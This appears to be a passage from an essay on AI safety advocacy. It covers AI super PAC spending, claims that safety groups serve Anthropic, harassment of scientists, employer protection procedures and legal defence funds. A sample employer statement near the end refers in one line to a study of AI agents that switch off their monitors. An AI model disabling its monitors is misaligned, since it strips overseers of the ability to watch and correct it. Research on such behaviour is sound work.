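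One election is not enough to separate these causes, because they overlapped and probably reinforced one another. The incidents may have worried both voters and OpenAI's staff, and the staff's protest may have made other donors nervous. Researchers would need comparable elections in which only some of these things happened. Other outside spenders lost too. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* calculates that only 44% of $3.2 billion in outside spending on the general election supported the winner.

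### What research finds about outside spending

In the same count, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%. This does not show that the spending caused those wins, since donors often support candidates who are already ahead.

Experiments and comparisons between similar places give better evidence. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, mostly on mail, phone calls and visits to voters' homes. They estimated that this contact had no effect, on average, on whom people voted for in general elections. It could persuade voters in primaries, where they cannot choose by party label. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied television advertising from 2000 to 2018 and found that it changed votes, much more in lower-level races than in presidential ones.

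None of this research covers AI super PACs, but it suggests that their money matters most in primaries, where they spent most of it. An advocacy group that wants to help a targeted legislator should therefore act before the primary, while voters know little about the candidates, because money saved for the general election would usually be wasted.

### The charge that safety groups serve Anthropic

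Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and had given $40 million by November. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent vast sums, according to WYSU (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic did not allow its money to be used on elections.

The restriction is weaker than it sounds. A nonprofit with $20 million from other donors might need it for both lobbying and elections. If a company gives it another $20 million for lobbying alone, the nonprofit can spend all of the original money on elections. Public First Action had enough from other donors to cover the $24.3 million it gave its three super PACs, but it does not have to name those donors, so outsiders cannot check where the money came from. The restriction also does not cover Anthropic's staff, who gave the super PACs about $3.2 million directly, including $1 million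 from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Opponents can fairly say that an AI company pays for much of the campaign to regulate AI. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* mentions the cynical view that the New York race was about which companies would influence the law. The charge also hurt Bores. In a June debate, Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies supporting him, according to Fortune (2026).

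Lasher's position is also the best answer to the broader charge. He supports much of what Bores proposed, though no AI company spent heavily to elect him, so these policies have support that Anthropic did not buy. Public First Action could strengthen its case by naming its other large donors, publishing the terms of Anthropic's gifts, and campaigning for a rule that Anthropic opposes.

Other safety groups should answer only for their own money. A group that has taken nothing from Anthropic could say:

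> Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action. We have received no money from either, and we list our donors here. We support this bill because it requires independent testing of every company's most powerful models, including Anthropic's.

A group that has received such money should state the amount. A research laboratory that tests Anthropic's models has a stronger reason to refuse it, because even a restricted gift would give readers grounds to doubt a favourable result.

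## Protecting the people who are targeted

Alex Bores had a campaign staff to help him deal with hostile advertising, but a researcher who is attacked may have nobody. If she stops speaking in public or moves to a safer subject, her opponents have succeeded without refuting anything.

### How common harassment is

In 2023 the campaign group Global Witness surveyed 468 climate scientists around the world. PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment* (2023) reports that 183 of them, or 39%, had experienced online harassment or abuse. Of these, 51% reported anxiety, 21% depression and 48% a loss of productivity. People who have suffered abuse may be more willing to answer questions about it, so the rate among all climate scientists may be lower.

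Desdemona Despair, a climate blog, reports that 73% of the surveyed scientists who appeared in the media every month had experienced abuse, compared with 12% of those who never appeared.

Global Witness' *Global Hating* (2023) found that nearly all the abused scientists, both men and women, had faced attacks on their work, but 34% of the women said that attackers had often targeted their sex or gender, compared with 3% of the men. Threats of physical violence were almost as common for men (16%) as for women (19%), while 13% of the women had received threats of sexual violence. *Two in five scientists report harassment and intimidation*, an article about a survey of more than 2,000 scientists in many fields, reports that perpetrators often work at the same institution as their targets.

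Health researchers have had similar experiences. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had commented publicly on COVID-19, and 15% of them had received death threats.

It is less clear how many scientists withdraw from public work. In the Global Witness survey, 41% of the abused scientists (about 75 people, or 16% of everyone surveyed) said the experience had made them less likely to post about climate on social media, while 23% (about 42 people, or 9% of everyone surveyed) said it had made them more likely to. The question covered only social media, so some of the 75 may still give interviews or testify.

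Campaigners may face more abuse than researchers. The Ecologist's *Environmentalists targeted on social media* describes a later Global Witness survey of more than 200 environmental campaigners, in which 92% reported online abuse. The two groups differ too much to compare directly, but an AI safety advocacy group should expect its spokespeople to need help.

### How researchers adapt

Mendy and Karlsson interviewed 30 climate researchers in Sweden for *Coping with an antagonistic climate* (2025). Twenty-one had faced hostile encounters or seen close colleagues face them. The attackers seldom discussed the research. They called researchers idiots or liars, and some threatened the researchers' children. The table shows how the researchers adapted and the downsides for them.

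| Adaptation | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving social media | Many left Twitter, now X | They lost a way of reaching the public, which Swedish law expects publicly employed academics to do |
| Avoiding the media | Several turned down television because abusive emails usually followed | Fewer people heard about the research |
| Changing the wording | One talked about a "protein shift" instead of eating less meat | Finding wording that suits an audience takes time and training |
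| Building relationships | Some got to know politicians or farmers over several years | Many lacked the time, and staying silent to keep goodwill can seem to endorse a bad policy |
| Becoming emotionally harder | Some carried on and tried to ignore the insults | The stress still affected their home lives |

Fear of the reaction influenced two decisions about publishing. One researcher withheld a result suggesting that an ecosystem was healthier than most scientists thought, partly because politicians might use it to justify taking more natural resources. The method was also unsuitable, which was a good reason not to publish. In the other case, a team worried that its result would provoke hatred, checked it and found a statistical mistake, and the corrected result was reasonable. An AI safety group could make the first researcher's mistake if it held back a reassuring test result because an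 opponent might quote it.

Some of the hostility came from environmentalists. Several researchers said people had called them climate deniers because their results contradicted the mainstream view. In one case, campaign groups spent months pressing for a retraction. The university did not ask for one and publicly defended academic freedom, but a colleague thought the university had abandoned the researcher. AI safety organisations should therefore also protect staff whose findings anger other safety advocates.

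Mendy and Karlsson invited people with large research grants, most of whom were probably well established. They could not interview anyone who had already left the field because of harassment, so the full harm may be greater than they found.

### The attack on Kids Plus Pediatrics

On 23 August 2017, Kids Plus Pediatrics, a children's medical practice in Pittsburgh, posted a 90-second video on Facebook recommending the HPV vaccine. The first reactions were positive. About three weeks later someone commented that the vaccine kills, and three more hostile comments followed within nine minutes. Over eight days, the practice received more than 10,000 of them, according to the Press Herald. Some were threats, such as "You'll burn in hell for killing babies."

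The next day a member of a closed Facebook group began sending the practice screenshots of people planning the attack. In one, a woman in Sydney told the others to move on to the practice's Yelp reviews. The practice's ratings fell as people who had never been patients posted bad reviews. Chad Hermann, the communications director, told WESA that he worked eight 18-hour days in a row, mostly alone (*New Analysis Of Social Media Illuminates Anti-Vaccine Fears*).

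The practice gave its records to researchers at the University of Pittsburgh. *It's not all about autism* (Hoffman, Felter and colleagues, 2019) identified 795 people who had posted threatening or extreme comments and studied a random sample of 197. Of these, 89% were women and 78% were parents. Only five of the 136 whose location was known lived in Pennsylvania, and the rest lived in 35 other states and eight other countries. The press wrongly reported that only five of all 800 or so commenters lived in Pennsylvania.

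The accounts seemed to belong to real people, many with years of family photographs and posts. Their objections were distrust of scientists, preference for alternative remedies, fear of side effects, and belief in a conspiracy. The screenshots show that the attack was coordinated, but there is no evidence that anyone paid for it, and it faded after eight days, so it does not qualify as an organised opposition campaign. Many of the commenters were probably sincere, but that did not reduce Hermann's workload.

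### The volunteer network

Todd Wolynn, the practice's chief executive, and Hermann later set up Shots Heard Round the World, a network that helps health workers under similar attack. It had nearly 600 vetted volunteers by March 2020, according to The New York Times' *A Call to Arms* (2020). When someone reports an attack, the network sends an alert by email or in a private group to its members, who post evidence on the target's page, argue with the attackers or teach the target how to block them. In three months they responded to about 10 large attacks and 60 smaller ones.

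Two targets spoke highly of the help. Brad Bigford, a nurse practitioner in Idaho, said the volunteers "saved me" when he was targeted for advertising flu vaccinations at a barber's shop. Nicole Baldwin, an Ohio paediatrician, received death threats over a 15-second video. The Hospitalist reports that 16 volunteers worked in shifts around the clock for a week to help her block more than 6,000 users. But nobody has compared these targets with similar people who had no help.

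Proactive campaigning worked less well. On 5 March 2020, the network supported a day of pro-vaccine posts under the hashtag #DoctorsSpeakUp. In a sample of the original tweets, 78.9% opposed vaccination, according to UPMC (2021), a medical centre linked to the University of Pittsburgh. Only 5.4% came from automated accounts. The researchers concluded that opponents had coordinated their response, but people can also join a popular hashtag on their own.

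AI safety groups could agree to lend each other staff when one of them is targeted. They should not send volunteers to argue with critics, because a crowd of strangers defending a laboratory can itself look like a coordinated attack. Staff should block people who make threats but leave honest questions up. In the United States, a public body needs legal advice before it blocks anyone, because blocking may violate the person's right to free speech.

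### Gretchen LeFever and her medical school

Kids Plus stood by its staff, but Gretchen LeFever's employer did much of the damage to her. LeFever was a psychologist at Eastern Virginia Medical School who studied attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In a 1999 study of 29,734 children, she reported that 8–10% took ADHD medication at school. She later reported that 17% had a diagnosis, according to their parents. The main account of what followed is *Shooting the Messenger* (Watson, Arcona and colleagues, 2013). LeFever is the lead author, under the name Watson, so it gives her side of the story.

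In March 2004 Russell Barkley, a prominent ADHD researcher who had received income from drug companies, wrote that her findings "deserve investigation". Within weeks someone sent the school an anonymous complaint accusing her of inflating the rates because she opposed medication. Nobody has identified the sender, and the timing does not prove a link to Barkley or the industry.

The school reviewed more than ten years of her research before she knew about the complaint. It also broke its own policy by confirming to journalists that it was investigating her. In July a committee unanimously found no misconduct. It found one apparent error in how a paper had described a survey question, but the error did not affect the conclusions.

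The school then gave LeFever approval to continue her research but withdrew it the next day. An outside consultant said that her study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had needed a stricter form of parental consent, and a school district official complained that LeFever had misled her about consent. LeFever denies this. In December the interim dean ended LeFever's research, put her on leave and promised local schools that nobody would ever use the data.

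The medical school eventually cleared her of every charge and gave her a sabbatical, but she could not restart the work. She lost her data and a regional coalition that had been training parents and teachers to manage children's behaviour without relying on drugs.

The school had a duty to examine the complaints, and parental consent is a serious matter in research on children. But if her account is accurate, the school should not have publicised an unfinished inquiry, and it could have corrected the consent procedure without destroying the whole programme. An institution can also help a project continue, as the American Cancer Society did when it paid for the part of Stanton Glantz's research that had lost federal funding.

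Telling people that an accused person has been cleared can help repair that person's reputation. *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?* (Greitemeyer and Sagioglou, 2015) reports two experiments in which people thought better of an accused researcher after learning that she was innocent. An employer should therefore send the result of an inquiry to everyone who heard about the accusation, including funders and partners.

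### A procedure for employers

Very little evidence shows which protective measures work. Calabria and Marks (2024) reviewed research on climate scientists' mental health in *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress*, but most of that research concerned distress about climate change itself. They describe their review as a first step towards developing methods of support. The steps below rest on practical guides, the cases above and common sense. Most are cheap enough to adopt without waiting for better evidence.

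Before any attack, the organisation should name a contact whom staff can call at any hour, and a deputy. The contact should be outside the targeted staff member's chain of command, since the harasser may be a colleague or manager. The contact should be able to hire a lawyer or pay for security without waiting for a meeting. Universities can adapt templates from the Researcher Support Consortium, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Scientists Engaging in Advocacy* recommends.

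When abuse starts, someone should save each message with its date, sender and link before blocking the account. This record will help if the police or a court becomes involved. PEN America, a free speech organisation, advises looking for patterns and signs of escalation.

The target should not have to read the messages. Hermann worked 144 hours over eight days, which six people could have shared at three hours a day each. Whoever reads the messages should pass threats to the named contact and factual criticism to the research team. They can save insults without replying. One of the Swedish researchers similarly suggested answering questions and ignoring comments.

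The employer should make a public statement within a day if the attack is already public. It can say that it is checking a disputed result, but it should keep any inquiry into a person's conduct confidential until it ends. For example:

> Dr Khan led our study of AI agents that switch off their monitors. Critics have questioned how we counted the results. We are checking the count and will publish our findings by 14 May. Dr Khan remains in charge of the project. She has received threats, which we have reported to the police. We ask people to send questions about the study to our office and not to contact her or her family.

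Targeted researchers need to know that their employer's lawyer represents the employer, which may want to settle a dispute by disowning them. Staff should have the number of an independent lawyer before they need one.

If a message mentions someone's home, family or a weapon, the contact should call the police at once. In Sweden, somebody posted one researcher's address on Facebook along with a complaint about his diesel car. Police patrolled outside Baldwin's home for several days. Bigford installed cameras and asked neighbours to watch for unfamiliar cars. An employer should pay for such precautions, and for a hotel if the person does not feel safe at home. It should also ask its supporters not to threaten or harass the attackers.

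### A legal defence fund

Climate researchers in the United States can get independent legal help from the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund (CSLDF). It was set up in 2011 to help with the costs of a lawsuit against Michael Mann. It has since helped more than 400 people, including a record 72 in 2025, according to CSLDF's *15 Years of Defending Science* (2026).

The fund offers free, confidential consultations, and it will advise a scientist whose legal interests conflict with those of her employer (CSLDF's *Legal Services*). LeFever could have used such advice. The fund also trains researchers before they are targeted. CSLDF's *A Pocket Guide for Scientists* (2020) covers records requests, subpoenas, threatening mail and hostile press coverage. The fund's lawyers are currently defending a professor whose research helped to win a case against fossil fuel companies. Her opponents have sued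 to obtain her private correspondence (CSLDF's *2025 Impact Report*, 2025).

Demand for the fund's help is still growing. In September 2026 its director, Lauren Kurtz, said she had never seen so many records requests in such a short time (CSLDF, 2026). The fund's figures show how many people asked for help, but not how many kept their jobs or carried on with their research. The fund also relies on donations, which gives it a reason to emphasise the threat.

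AI safety seemed to have no equivalent in 2025, when Encode and the Midas Project had to find their own lawyers after OpenAI subpoenaed them. It is unclear whether anyone has set one up since. AI researchers can ask CSLDF for a consultation, because it accepts scientists from all disciplines. Nonprofits can apply to United for Freedoms LDF, a general US fund that helps organisations and individuals pay for legal defence when litigation or government action threatens their rights.

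A dedicated fund would be affordable if enough groups shared the cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 AI safety organisations each have a 5% chance per year of facing an $80,000 legal bill. In an average year, three of them would face one, for a total of $240,000, or $4,000 per member. A bad year could cost several times as much, so the fund would need reserves and a limit on each claim.

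The fund should refuse money from AI companies, which might one day be on the other side of a case. It should also help researchers whose findings disappoint the safety movement. If a scientist reports that a feared AI capability is weaker than expected and advocates try to get her dismissed, she needs a lawyer as much as Encode did.
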